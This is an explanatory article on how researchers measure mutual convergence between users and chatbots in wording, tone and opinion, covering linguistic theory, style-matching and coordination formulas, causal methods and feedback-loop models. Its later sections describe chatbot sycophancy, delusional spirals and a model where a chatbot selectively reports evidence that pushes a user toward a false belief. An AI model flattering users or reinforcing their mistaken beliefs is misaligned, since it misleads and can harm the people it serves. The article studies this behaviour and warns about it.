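# Measuring mutual entrainment between users and chatbots over long conversations

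## What entrainment is, and how a chatbot differs from a human partner

Entrainment is the tendency of two parties in a conversation to become more alike in wording, emotional tone or opinion because of the exchange. Psychologists and linguists have studied it between people for about fifty years, under names that include accommodation, alignment, mimicry and synchrony. With chatbots built on large language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text how to continue a text plausibly), the new question is whether the person becomes more like the chatbot, the chatbot becomes more like the person, or both.

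In an invented exchange, a woman tells a chatbot that a colleague has ignored her report for a week, and asks whether she should mind. The chatbot calls this a "feedback gap" and suggests that the colleague is probably busy. She replies, "there was a feedback gap last month too!!" The chatbot copies her clipped style, including the exclamation mark, and agrees that two gaps are frustrating. Her next message is angrier. By the tenth message, the chatbot is describing a pattern of disrespect, and the woman, who began by asking whether she should mind, is certain of it. She has adopted the chatbot's phrase, the chatbot has adopted her irritated tone, and both now express a harsher view of the colleague, although the conversation has added no information about the colleague's reasons.

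Entrainment is mutual when each side changes in response to the other. In user-side convergence, the user becomes more like the chatbot; model-side convergence is the reverse. A transcript can show plenty of one and very little of the other, so researchers have to measure them separately. Wording, tone and opinion can also converge separately, as when two people share a vocabulary but detest each other's politics.

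### Why people grow alike

Communication accommodation theory, which the social psychologist Howard Giles and colleagues have developed since the 1970s, holds that people adapt their speech for social reasons. An early statement of the theory, *A new approach to the dynamics of speech*, starts from research on similarity and attraction, which found that people are more likely to like someone who becomes more similar to them. Someone who moves closer to a partner's dialect or pause length may therefore be seeking approval. People who want to mark their distance diverge from their partner's speech instead, so Giles and Ogay treat communication as an indicator of the social distance between two speakers.

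*Communication Accommodation Theory* (Giles and Gardikiotis, 2025) includes among the theory's current principles that speakers bring expectations about how much adjustment is appropriate. Convergence improves rapport and understanding when it is well calibrated but harms them when it is badly calibrated, so more convergence is not necessarily better. Speakers can adjust too much (overaccommodation), for example by slowing down and simplifying every word for an elderly listener who hears well, or too little (underaccommodation).

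Simon Garrod and Martin Pickering, two psychologists of language, attribute entrainment to priming instead. In their interactive alignment account, hearing a word or grammatical construction activates a mental representation of it. People use the same representations to understand and to speak, so the listener becomes more likely to use that word or construction in turn. *Why is conversation so easy?* (Garrod and Pickering, 2004) describes this process as largely unconscious. Alignment occurs at several levels at once, from sounds and words through syntax to the "situation model", a speaker's picture of who and what is under discussion, and alignment at one level promotes alignment at the others. For example, people are more likely to say the unusual phrase "the sheep that is red" after hearing "the goat that is red" than after "the door that is red", because sheep and goats are related in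 meaning.

Garrod and Pickering's favourite evidence comes from a game in which two players in different rooms describe their positions in a maze. Some pairs came to describe the maze as a collection of shapes, using invented terms such as "right indicator", while others described it as a network of paths. These schemes were often idiosyncratic, but both members of a pair ended up using the same one. Neither player then needs to keep track of how the other sees the maze, and they argue that this saving of effort is why conversation is so easy.

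People can be aligned in this sense and still disagree. Two people who are arguing still have to mean the same person by the same name. In a longer paper of the same year, *Toward a mechanistic psychology of dialogue*, Pickering and Garrod add that even a player who lied about his position would probably use his partner's scheme to describe it. So a user and a chatbot may come to share a vocabulary for the user's problem without agreeing about it.

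To explain how people come to share an emotional tone, the social psychologist Elaine Hatfield and her colleagues proposed a theory of "primitive emotional contagion", the automatic spread of feeling. According to *Emotional Contagion as a Precursor to Collective Emotions* (Hatfield, Forbes and Rapson, 2013), people mimic the faces, voices and postures around them, and feedback from their own muscles and voice then gives them a weaker version of the other person's emotion. To test the vocal part, Hatfield's group told volunteers that they were helping to test telephone equipment and asked them to reproduce recorded sounds with the acoustic pattern of joy, love, sadness, fear or anger. The volunteers' own moods shifted toward the emotion whose sounds they had made. Theorists still dispute how much such feedback matters and how specific it is to each emotion.

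Some of this may carry over to typed conversation, though the lack of faces and voices is a fair reason for doubt. The best evidence is *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, in which researchers reduced the number of emotional posts in Facebook users' news feeds. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote fewer positive and more negative posts themselves, and users who saw fewer negative posts did the reverse. But the experiment measured only what people wrote, and a person can pick up gloomy words without feeling gloomy. *Broadening the Perspective on Emotional Contagion and Emotional Mimicry* collects evidence that emotions spread selectively, under the control of social factors.

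All three theories explain changes in wording and mood better than changes in belief. Wanting approval gives a speaker a motive to seem to agree, and a shared understanding of the situation makes an argument easier to follow. Neither guarantees that anyone changes their mind, so studies have to measure opinion directly to show that it changed.

### Agreements with one particular partner

Some of the convergence between people is specific to a particular pair. Different people name the same thing in very different ways. In one study by Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark, speakers in different conversations had only a 10 percent chance of choosing the same term for a common object. But two people who keep referring to the same object in a conversation settle on the same term, which is called lexical entrainment. In 1996, Brennan and Clark explained this by a conceptual pact, a temporary and usually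 unspoken agreement between two speakers to think of the object in a certain way. Speakers tend to revise their terms when their partner changes.

Hearing the words does not seem to be enough for such a pact. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) had "directors" describe unusual figures to one partner and then to a second, so that each partner could put them in order. With the first partner, descriptions went from long and tentative to short and definite. Directors kept using the short forms if the second partner had been a silent participant in the first conversation. Their descriptions became less efficient again if the second partner had heard that conversation and seen the figures without being a participant. Directors treated someone who had only listened much like a complete stranger.

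A theory of pure priming does not easily explain this, since the director's recent words were the same in every case. Brennan and Metzing (2004) argue more generally, in *Two steps forward, one step back*, that the interactive alignment model ignores how flexibly speakers fit their language to a specific partner. Researchers can also use this fitting as a practical test, because similarity that comes from the exchange itself should be higher between real partners than between people who never spoke to each other.

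### What convergence does for a pair, and why partners also diverge

Moderate convergence between people is mostly associated with good things. Giles and Gardikiotis list less social distance, better rapport, more mutual understanding and more satisfaction. Many studies use function words, such as pronouns, articles and prepositions, which carry style more than topic. *Who Accommodates Whom?* (Chen, Guan and Jeong, 2026) cites earlier findings that similar use of these words predicts whether a relationship begins and how cohesive a group is. Cause and effect are hard to separate. Garrod and Pickering cite an experiment in which people mimicked a partner's movements more when they intended to establish rapport, so liking can produce similarity as well as result from it.

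The evidence on whether linguistic alignment helps cooperation is mixed. *Joint perceptual decision-making*, which discusses pairs who had to reach a shared judgement about something they had seen, reports that high alignment tends to help in some kinds of problem solving, but calls it disputable whether it always does. Its extreme example is echolalia, where one speaker just repeats the other, which makes the conversation useless even though alignment is perfect.

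Ordinary conversation contains a good deal of divergence. In *Divergence in Dialogue*, Healey, Purver and Howes (2014) compared the grammar of each turn with that of earlier turns in two collections of everyday British conversation, one of 6,616 turns and one of 95,169. They estimated chance similarity from artificial conversations made of randomly paired turns, and corrected for repeated words, since repeating a verb tends to repeat its grammar too. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity to the partner's last turn was 0.024 below chance in the smaller collection and 0.011 below in the larger, and the difference disappeared by the third turn back. Priming should instead make people reuse each other's constructions more than chance, most of all in the very next turn.

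These differences are small, but they are the opposite of what the theory predicts. Healey and colleagues think this is because people have to move a conversation forward. People pick up a partner's word to question, correct or joke about it, and that takes a new construction. In their data, one speaker mentions that it is Eileen's anniversary, and the other replies, "Oh bugger Eileen!" They also point out that the best experimental evidence for grammatical priming comes from tasks in which participants could only describe a picture or say "Please repeat". Garrod and Pickering allow that speakers can inhibit alignment when it conflicts with their goals, so these results don't refute the theory, but this allowance makes its predictions about free conversation much weaker.

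Partners also diverge because they play different roles. Miao, Dale and Galati (2023), in *(Mis)align*, distinguish synchrony, in which people do the same thing at the same time, from complementarity, in which they coordinate actions that may differ in kind or timing. When one person tells a story and the other listens, the teller's long sentences and the listener's "no, really?" differ because the conversation is going well. Chen and colleagues cite a study of collaborative problem solving in which similarity of words and syntax fell over time while similarity of meaning rose. Falling similarity therefore doesn't prove that rapport has failed.

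### How a chatbot differs

A chatbot writes a reply one fragment at a time. At each step, the model computes how probable each possible next fragment is, given the text so far, and the software picks one. That text includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages and the chatbot's earlier replies, up to a maximum length called the context window. The model's parameters do not change during an ordinary conversation, so any drift in its style toward the user's comes from the text in the window. For example, slang in the window makes more slang probable, because slang tends to follow slang in the human writing the model learned from.

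This resembles priming, but text from much earlier in the conversation can still have an effect. Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, found that copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gradually adapted their grammar to each other as they conversed. They suggest that one possible explanation is that the model conditions its language on the previous conversation and can retain far more of the exact words than a person can. They still avoid the terms "priming" and "alignment" because a language model doesn't explicitly represent its partner's language or consciously decide to coordinate. The chatbot's own replies also influence what it writes next. An indignant reply at turn five is part of the input at turn six, so the chatbot's tone can persist even after the user has calmed down.

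Some products also have a stored memory, which saves notes about the user or retrieves passages from earlier conversations and places them in the context window when a new conversation begins. Without it, a phrase that the two worked out on Monday is unavailable to the chatbot in a new conversation on Tuesday, though the user still remembers it. With it, the chatbot can bring up a nickname or a grievance at once. The chatbot can keep its side of a conceptual pact only while the text is available, whereas a pact between people lasts as long as both remember it.

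After a model has learned from text, developers commonly refine it by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare sample replies and training makes replies like the preferred ones more probable. Where raters prefer to hear that they are right, this rewards agreement. The result is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Chen and colleagues cite several studies in which models trained this way tend to validate what users say and mirror their style. These two tendencies are distinct, since a chatbot can copy a user's slang while correcting the user's factual errors. Sycophancy also need not show up as growing similarity, because a chatbot that agrees completely with the first message cannot converge any further.

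Human partners also have less stamina than chatbots. They get tired, bored or irritated, and eventually they leave. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) hypothesizes that chatbots' lack of such limits is one thing that lets their replies become more and more personal. The paper is about an extreme case, long conversations in which a chatbot helps to build up a user's delusions, but the point about limits also applies to the woman with the unread report. By the fourth message, a friend might have changed the subject or told her to ask the colleague. A chatbot keeps replying until the user stops, unless the user reaches a usage cap or, rarely, the chatbot refuses to continue.

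The division of roles is also more fixed. Chen and colleagues observe that a chatbot cannot compete for roles as a human partner does, so they expect a different balance between convergence and complementarity. The user can still be primed and still tends to apply social rules to computers. Giles and Gardikiotis describe a study in which people judged social robots that overaccommodated more favourably than robots that underaccommodated. Users may therefore tolerate too much accommodation from a chatbot, in which case their displeasure would not limit it.

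Growing alike can be a sign of understanding or the result of a feedback loop. In the benign case, each side adjusts, and the movement slows once the adjustment has served its purpose. Giles and Gardikiotis cite research on the text messages of new romantic couples as evidence that partners reach a point where they stop converging. In runaway convergence, each side's movement produces further movement by the other, so a shared tone or belief grows or persists instead of settling. Both cases could show the same borrowed phrases and warm agreement at a single moment, so to tell them apart, a researcher has to know how similarity changes over the conversation and whether each side is moving because the other did.

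## How convergence is measured in a transcript

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether two speakers have become more alike. *Coordinating Chaos* (Litterer, Jurgens and Card, 2025) identifies 25 methods that work on text. Most compare two speakers' language over a whole conversation or a series of turns. Others test whether one speaker tends to depart from their usual language when the other does. Only three measure whether the speakers' language becomes more similar over time.

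### Counting function words

Language style matching compares how often two speakers use each class of function words. For one class, such as articles, the score is

1 − |p1 − p2| / (p1 + p2 + 0.0001)

where p1 and p2 are the shares of each speaker's words that belong to the class. The 0.0001 prevents division by zero when neither speaker uses the class at all. If 6 percent of a user's words and 9 percent of a chatbot's words are articles, the score is 1 − 0.03/0.1501, or about 0.80. Researchers then average over the classes. Durandard, Dhawan and Poibeau (2025), in *Language Style Matching in Large Language Models*, use eight, and cite a usual range of 0.83 to 0.94 for human conversations.

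Function words suit this purpose because people use them constantly and process them largely without awareness, as *Language Style Matching Predicts Relationship Initiation and Stability* (Ireland, Slatcher and colleagues, 2011) explains. In the study's transcripts of 40 speed dates, both people wanted further contact in 33.3 percent of the pairs whose use of function words was more similar than the median, compared with 9.1 percent of the other pairs.

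But the daters may have talked alike before they met. *A robust framework for estimating linguistic alignment in Twitter conversations* (Doyle, Yurovsky and Frank, 2016) raises this objection and adds an extreme case. If one person uses a pronoun only in reply to messages without one, and their partner uses pronouns in half of their messages, both use them equally often. The score is then close to a perfect 1, although the first person is systematically doing the opposite of the second. The score is also symmetrical, so it can't show which person adapted to the other. It is erratic for short messages too, because two messages score 1 for negations if neither contains one, but almost 0 if only one does.

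The coordination score has a direction. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee (2011), in *Chameleons in imagined conversations*, define it for each feature as

P(reply has the feature | prompt has it) − P(reply has the feature)

where the prompt is simply the message that the reply answers, whoever wrote it. Suppose that 40 of 100 prompts contain an article. Of the replies to those 40, 30 contain an article too, and so do 20 of the replies to the other 60. The score is 30/40 − 50/100, or 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. A negative score indicates divergence. With the chatbot's messages as prompts, the score measures how the user responds to the chatbot, and with the user's messages as prompts, the reverse. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee preferred it to an ordinary correlation because a correlation also penalizes a reply for containing an article when the prompt (say, "What?") had none, and that is hardly a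 failure to accommodate.

"Chameleons in Imagined Conversations" (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee, 2011) reports positive convergence scores for all nine classes of function words in about 220,000 exchanges from film scripts, where a screenwriter writes both sides. A positive score can therefore appear without two people influencing each other.

The score also depends on how common the feature is. Doyle and colleagues show that it equals

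(1 − P(prompt has it)) × (P(reply has it | prompt has it) − P(reply has it | prompt lacks it))

In the example this is 0.6 × (0.75 − 0.33), which is again 0.25. If 80 of the 100 prompts contain an article and the replier responds to each type of prompt exactly as before, the score falls to 0.2 × 0.42, or about 0.08. Doyle and colleagues therefore measure the effect on the logarithm of the feature's odds. In both versions of the example, the odds are 3 to 1 after a prompt with an article and 1 to 2 after a prompt without one, a sixfold difference.

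The choice of measure can change the conclusion. In WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, Durandard and colleagues found style matching below the usual human range, whereas *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) found that ChatGPT coordinated with its users about twice as strongly as they did with it.

### Words, syntax, meaning, tone and stance

Measures based on function words miss the most visible kind of entrainment, when one side repeats the other's phrase. The simplest measure of this is the fraction of distinct words in the reply that also appear in the prompt. If the prompt is "there was a feedback gap last month too" and the reply is "a second feedback gap is frustrating", three of the reply's six distinct words ("a", "feedback" and "gap") appear in the prompt, so the overlap is 0.5. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) calls this measure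 "token novelty", although a higher value means more repetition and therefore more convergence.

Long prompts inflate this measure, because a 300-word message contains most of the common words that any reply would use. One correction is to divide by the length of the prompt as well, which gives 3/(8 × 6), or about 0.06, in the example. Doyle and colleagues point out that replies to short prompts can then score much higher than replies to long ones, because the highest possible score is one divided by the length of the prompt.

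*ALIGN*, by Duran, Paxton and Fusaroli, presented an open-source program meant to make results from different studies easier to compare. The program scores each pair of successive turns for repeated words, repeated syntax and similar meaning. It can reduce words to their root forms, so that "gaps" matches "gap". It compares syntax as sequences of parts of speech, so "the late report" matches "a busy colleague" because both consist of an article, an adjective and a noun. *Verbal entrainment in autism spectrum disorder and first-degree relatives* describes how the program scores each speaker's alignment with the other separately and builds a baseline by randomly pairing speakers from different conversations. According to *Can Large Language Models Simulate Spoken Human Conversations?*, it also drops turns of fewer than three words. This is sensible for measuring grammar, but it removes replies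 such as "yes exactly" or "thanks!!", which may show a user's agreement and tone most clearly.

To compare meaning, researchers usually turn each message into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then calculate the cosine of the angle between two lists by multiplying them number by number, adding up the products, and dividing by the product of the lists' lengths as vectors. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but for the two-number lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) the cosine is (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96. A cosine of 1 means that the lists point the same way. A high cosine doesn't rule out disagreement. "He is ignoring you on purpose" and "he is not ignoring you on purpose" are likely to have close embeddings because they are about the same thing and use nearly the same words.

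These measures can disagree, so whether alignment appears to rise, fall or stay the same can depend on which one is used. Bunzeck and Padovani (2026), in *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible*, applied several of them to conversations that GPT-4 wrote between adults and children of different ages. Between the simulated ages of 2 and 15, overlap in parts of speech rose from 0.38 to 0.65, similarity of meaning between successive turns fell from 0.49 to 0.38, and overlap in single words barely changed. They suspect that the longer turns at higher ages leave more room for repeated words but also cover a wider range of meanings.

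To measure convergence in emotional tone, researchers use a program to score the sentiment of each message, then compute the Pearson correlation between the two sides' scores, which is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. Fundal, Rambøll and Olsen (2025), in *Alignment, Exploration, and Novelty in Human-AI Interaction*, did this for stories that museum visitors wrote in turns with GPT-4o. They correlated the score of each visitor passage with that of the model passage that followed, and the score of each model passage with that of the next visitor passage. They first scored sentiment by comparing embeddings of the text with those of positive and negative words, but the scores fell in a suspiciously narrow range, so they also scored the passages with a Danish sentiment dictionary as a check.

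A correlation measures whether two series rise and fall together, not how far apart they are. If a user's messages have sentiment scores of −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4 and the chatbot's replies have scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the correlation is 1, even though each reply scores one point higher than the user's message.

For opinion, a rater can place each message on a scale, for example from −3 (the colleague is certainly not being disrespectful) to +3 (the colleague certainly is). Stance distance is then |user's rating − chatbot's rating|. If the user starts at +1 and the chatbot at −1, the distance is 2. If both end at +3, it falls to 0, but it would also fall to 0 if both settled at 0, which is a much less worrying outcome. If both start at +1 and climb together to +3, the distance is 0 throughout and does not reflect the escalation at all. A study of runaway convergence therefore has to report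 both positions as well as the distance.

### Static similarity, drift and growth

These numbers mean little without a comparison, because any two English texts have a lot in common. Researchers therefore compute a shuffled baseline, the similarity between a turn and one from an unrelated conversation. Static similarity is how much more alike real partners' turns are than these random pairs, averaged over the conversation. Progressive convergence is the growth of that extra similarity from turn to turn.

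Chen and colleagues estimate both with a single regression. They compare each user message once with the chatbot's preceding message and once with a random chatbot message from another conversation, and fit

S = β0 + β1 × Within + β2 × Turn + β3 × Within × Turn + u + ε

S is the similarity. Within is 1 for a real pair and 0 for a random one. Turn is the turn number minus its average, u allows each conversation its own general level, and ε is the remaining error. Suppose that the similarity of real pairs rises in a straight line from 0.50 at turn 1 to 0.68 at turn 10, while that of random pairs rises from 0.48 to 0.57. Then:

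- β0, the similarity of random pairs at the average turn, is 0.525.
- β1, the average gap between real and random pairs, is 0.065. This is the static similarity.
- β2, the drift of the baseline, is 0.01 per turn.
- β3, the growth of the gap, is also 0.01 per turn. This is the progressive convergence.

Half of the rise in similarity would also have appeared in a comparison with a stranger's messages, so a study that followed only the real pairs would have reported twice the true growth.

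Chen and colleagues run the regression in both directions because a one-sided version is ambiguous. If a chatbot immediately copies a user who never changes, the user's next message will still resemble the chatbot's last message more than it resembles a random one, which would look like convergence by the user. Comparing the two directions helps most in explaining growth in the gap between those two resemblances. If the gap widens on the user's side and stays flat on the chatbot's, continued copying by the chatbot is a poor explanation.

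The estimates are still sensitive to how the analysis is done. Comparing each message with one random partner gives a noisy baseline, and two versions of Chen and colleagues' analysis gave p-values of 0.056 and 0.003 for the user's progressive convergence. They then repeated the random draw ten times and found a significant effect every time. The choice of turns also matters. The chatbot's first reply is unusually close to the user's opening message, and including it changes the chatbot's slope from flat to clearly negative.

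A user can also converge progressively on a chatbot's style while the coordination score stays the same. For example, a chatbot might hedge (with "perhaps" or "probably") in 80 of every 100 messages. Early on, the user hedges in 28 of the 80 replies to those messages and in 2 of the other 20, so the coordination score is 28/80 − 30/100 = 0.05. Later, the user hedges in 52 of the 80 and 8 of the 20, and the score is still 52/80 − 60/100 = 0.05. But the user's overall hedging rate has gone from 30 to 60 percent, much closer to the chatbot's 80 percent. The style-matching score calculated from these percentages rises from 0.55 to 0.86.

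This happens because the coordination score subtracts the replier's current habit. Once hedging becomes a habit for the user, the score no longer counts it as a response to the chatbot. Blevins also notes in a footnote that speakers who keep coordinating at a steady rate will become more alike over time. This subtraction may explain why Blevins found no consistent trend over time in WildChat while Chen and colleagues found progressive convergence among its users.

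### Which side moves the other

To find out whether either side moved because of the other, researchers usually start with cross-lagged regression. For a score such as anger, it predicts each user message from the two messages before it:

user's next score = a + b × user's last score + c × chatbot's last score + error

Here b is the self-influence, the effect of the user's earlier message on the user's later one, and c is the cross-influence, the effect of the chatbot's reply on that later message. A second equation similarly predicts the chatbot's score from its own last reply and the user's latest message. Suppose a is 0, b is 0.6 and c is 0.3. If a user message scores 4 for anger and the reply scores 2, the predicted score for the user's next message is 2.4 + 0.6 = 3.0. If the reply had scored 6, the prediction would have been 2.4 + 1.8 = 4.2. Researchers have applied a related method,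 the latent-influence model, to logs donated by people who were harmed.

The term for self-influence is essential because angry people tend to stay angry for a while. Suppose that the correlation between one user message and the next is 0.8, and that the chatbot copies the user's tone with a correlation of 0.7 but has no effect on the user. The chatbot's replies will still correlate with the user's next messages at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Fundal and colleagues' correlations lack this control. Their correlation from the model to the next visitor was close to zero, but a positive one would have been hard to interpret.

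Including the user's last score in the regression does not fully solve the problem if the scores are noisy. A sentiment program may rate a furious but polite message as mild. If the chatbot's reply reflects the fury, it contains information about the user's real mood that the user's score missed, and the regression will show an influence that the chatbot never had. Stable differences between people cause a similar error when researchers pool many users, so it is better to measure how far each person departs from their own average.

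Granger causality generalizes the same idea. Series A Granger-causes series B if the past of both series predicts B better than B's past alone. A researcher fits two models of the user's scores, one using only the user's earlier messages and the other using the chatbot's as well. If adding the chatbot's messages lowers the average squared error from 1.00 to 0.80, and a drop that large would be unlikely by chance, the chatbot Granger-causes the user's tone. A common measure of strength is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the errors, here ln(1.00/0.80), or about 0.22.

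Granger causality tests whether one speaker's earlier scores help predict the other's later scores, which doesn't establish that one speaker influenced the other. Suppose a user writes, "it gets worse, wait for what he did on Friday". The chatbot replies with alarm, and the user then angrily describes what happened. The chatbot's alarm helps predict the user's anger, but the events of Friday caused it. No regression on the scores can remove this error unless they record the hint in the user's first message. The method can also miss real influence. For example, a chatbot's tone that hardly varies predicts little, even if a different tone would have calmed the user.

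An experiment addresses this directly by randomly assigning the chatbot's tone. Chen and colleagues say that confirming their result would require changing the model's style mid-conversation. A researcher with access to the model can approximate such an experiment afterward by editing the user's message, regenerating the chatbot's reply many times, and comparing the results. This works only for the chatbot's side, because the user's replies can't be regenerated.

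### How similarity can arise without influence

Some errors affect nearly every measure described so far, and the most obvious comes from a shared topic. Suppose two people are discussing what a lease forbids, and 90 percent of each person's messages contain a negation. In another conversation, about a holiday, only 10 percent do. Within each conversation, neither person's use of negations depends on the other's. But if a researcher pools 100 exchanges from each conversation, 82 of the 100 replies to prompts with a negation also contain one. Only half of all replies do, so the coordination score is 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32.

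A baseline drawn from other conversations does not remove the similarity that comes from a shared topic, unless those conversations are about the same topic. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee kept the topic fixed in two ways. They compared a message with the reply after next instead of the immediate reply, and they shuffled the order of each speaker's turns within a conversation. Scores fell in both cases, so topic alone could not explain the convergence in immediate replies.

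Differences in message length can seriously inflate coordination scores. If each word has a 5 percent chance of being an article, a 5-word message has a 23 percent chance of containing at least one, and a 50-word message has a 92 percent chance. If half of the exchanges consist of two 5-word messages and half consist of two 50-word messages, the coordination score for articles is about 0.21, even though neither participant's use of articles depends on the other's.

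Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Understanding Confounding Effects in Linguistic Coordination*, tested how much reply length affects measured coordination in US Supreme Court hearings and discussions among Wikipedia editors. They measured coordination by mutual information, the amount by which knowing whether a prompt has a feature reduces uncertainty about whether the reply has it, and then recomputed it for replies of equal length. When lawyers replied to judges, the score for impersonal pronouns fell by a factor of about 6.7 and that for articles by about 4.8. When judges replied to lawyers, the scores for five of the eight features dropped to practically zero. Earlier work had found that lawyers coordinated more with judges than the reverse and had taken this as a sign of status, but most of that difference also disappeared when replies of equal length were compared.

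Some coordination remained. In the Supreme Court data, it disappeared when Gao and colleagues shuffled the replies within each case, which suggests that speakers were responding turn by turn. The Wikipedia results were inconclusive.

Chatbot transcripts add a further difficulty because the chatbot's messages are much longer than the user's. In the conversations that Chen and colleagues studied, the median user message had 18 words or word fragments and the median chatbot message had 271. A message that long contains nearly every class of function word, whatever the user wrote. If 98 percent of the chatbot's messages contain a preposition, its coordination score for prepositions cannot exceed 1 − 0.98 = 0.02. By Doyle and colleagues' formula, the user's score cannot exceed 0.02 either. A low score may therefore reflect only this ceiling, not a lack of coordination. Rates per word avoid the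 ceiling, but in an 18-word message one extra "I" changes the rate by more than 5 percentage points.

Both sides can also follow a common trend. Chen and colleagues found that people say "I" less as a conversation goes on, both in human telephone calls and with GPT-4o. When two speakers change in parallel but independently, a regression can easily show influence where there is none. Gao and colleagues warn that shuffling cannot separate a common trend from influence, because it removes the trend along with any response to the partner. A better baseline would match turns by position, so that a user's tenth message is compared with a tenth message from another conversation. Chen and colleagues drew their baseline turns from any point in the other conversation. Their baseline was flat, which makes a large common trend less likely, but a trend specific to a topic could still widen the gap between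 real conversations and the baseline.

Another false trend appears when conversations end early. Imagine 100 conversations, half with a constant similarity of 0.8 and half with a constant 0.4. If the less similar half all stop after turn 5, average similarity jumps from 0.6 to 0.8 at turn 6, even though no conversation has changed. Of the 29,037 WildChat conversations with at least two turns that Durandard and colleagues analysed, only 613 reached ten turns and 66 reached twenty. *Exploring Linguistic Style Matching in Online Communities* (2023) found more accommodation in longer discussions, up to a point, so the conversations that last may well differ from the rest.

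The usual remedy is to estimate the change within each conversation, or to keep only conversations that lasted through the whole period. Chen and colleagues also found a correlation of just 0.011 between conversation length and similarity. That is reassuring about the level of similarity, but it would not reveal whether users leave because a conversation has begun to diverge.

Comparing one change with the next can produce an apparent return to normal. Fundal and colleagues divided each visitor's session into three stages and measured the gap between the visitor's sentiment and the model's in each. The change in the gap from the first stage to the second predicted an opposite change from the second to the third, with a slope of −0.68, or −0.45 when a second model played the visitor. They call this a rubber-band effect. But the second stage's gap is added in the first change and subtracted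 in the second, so an unusually high value there produces a rise followed by a fall. Three unrelated random numbers with equal variance would give a slope of −0.5. The steeper slope for real visitors could also arise without a rubber-band effect if their gaps varied about twice as much, measured by variance, in the second stage as in the first.

Automatic ratings can make one partner appear to influence the other when no influence exists. Researchers increasingly use a language model to rate messages, and some show it the partner's previous message so that it can interpret lines like "there was one last month too!!" Some of the partner's tone may then leak into the rating. If each rating of a user's message reflects 80 percent the user's own tone and 20 percent that of the chatbot's last reply, a cross-lagged regression will find a cross-influence of about 0.2 even if the chatbot had no effect.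 Rating every message in isolation prevents this, but the model will misread some messages. Researchers can also measure the leak by having the model rate the same message after a calm reply and again after an angry one.

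## Theories and formal models of runaway convergence

A user and a chatbot can influence each other for a long time without running away. A simple loop, invented here as an illustration, shows where the boundary lies. Let u be how far the user's anger is above its usual level, and v the same for the anger in the chatbot's replies. After each exchange,

next u = a × u + b × v

next v = c × u + d × v

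The weights a and d are the self-influences, b and c are the cross-influences, and none is negative. Suppose a and d are below 1, so that each side's deviations would die out if the other side had no effect on it. Deviations in the whole system then die out if (1 − a)(1 − d) is greater than bc, grow if it is smaller, and persist if the two are equal.

If the chatbot's tone is held fixed at v, the user's anger settles at v × b/(1 − a). If the user's anger then stays at that level, the chatbot's tone settles at c/(1 − d) times that level. One trip around the loop therefore multiplies the original tone by bc/((1 − a)(1 − d)). If this factor is less than 1, the tone shrinks on each trip and approaches zero.

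Suppose a = d = 0.5, with the user starting at 1 and the chatbot at 0. If b = c = 0.4, then bc is 0.16, which is below 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and both sides are at about 0.17 after ten exchanges. If b = c = 0.6, then bc is 0.36, which is above 0.25, and both sides are at about 1.3 after ten exchanges and 3.4 after twenty.

The gap between the two sides shrinks equally fast in both cases, from 1 to 0.01 within two exchanges, so similarity alone can't distinguish the two cases.

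The loop also cannot run away if a and d are below 1 and either cross-influence is zero, as when a chatbot copies its user but does not influence the user in return. Strong self-influence makes a runaway easier, and with a = d = 0.8, cross-influences just above 0.2 are enough.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) prove a similar theorem about beliefs in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. In their model, many people estimate an unknown quantity from their own noisy measurements. An AI system pools their opinions and broadcasts the result, which each person treats as independent evidence even though it partly reflects their own earlier opinion. The AI gives each person's opinion a weight of λ1, and each person gives the AI's a weight of λ2, where a weight of 1 means that the other's opinion counts as much as one's own. Beliefs converge on the truth if the number of people times λ1λ2 is at most 1, and lock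 in to a false value if it is greater than 1.

For a single user, this is the loop's condition with a = d = 0, and it requires at least one party to trust the other more than itself. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to meet the condition. But Qiu and colleagues are describing models that developers keep retraining on what users say, so the theorem applies to a single conversation only by analogy.

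### How a rational user can spiral

The most worrying form of runaway convergence is the delusional spiral, a long conversation in which a chatbot repeatedly endorses and elaborates a user's implausible beliefs. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) ask whether a user must reason badly to fall into such a spiral. They begin with Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who, within weeks of starting to talk with a chatbot, believed that he was trapped in a false universe.

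Its imaginary user is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In the model, they are. She is a Bayesian reasoner, which means that she holds each answer with some probability and revises it according to how much likelier the new evidence would be under one answer than under the other. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 60 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 60 percent of the time.
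2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each has a 3 in 5 chance of favouring the truth and a 2 in 5 chance of favouring the falsehood.
3. The chatbot tells her about one of them.
4. She updates her beliefs.

At the third step, the chatbot is sycophantic with probability π, meaning that it makes whichever claim would most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, true or not. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully. Neither behavior involves a plan to convince her of anything.

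Chandra and colleagues first assume a naïve user who takes every reply to be an honest random pick. Each claim then multiplies or divides her odds on the falsehood by 1.5. If she starts at 50 percent, one misleading claim makes her 60 percent sure of the falsehood, a second makes her 69 percent sure, and twelve more claims for it than against it take her past 99 percent. As she becomes surer, she voices the false belief more often and so receives more support for it. At π = 0.5, claims push her away from the truth on average once she is more than 60 percent sure of the falsehood.

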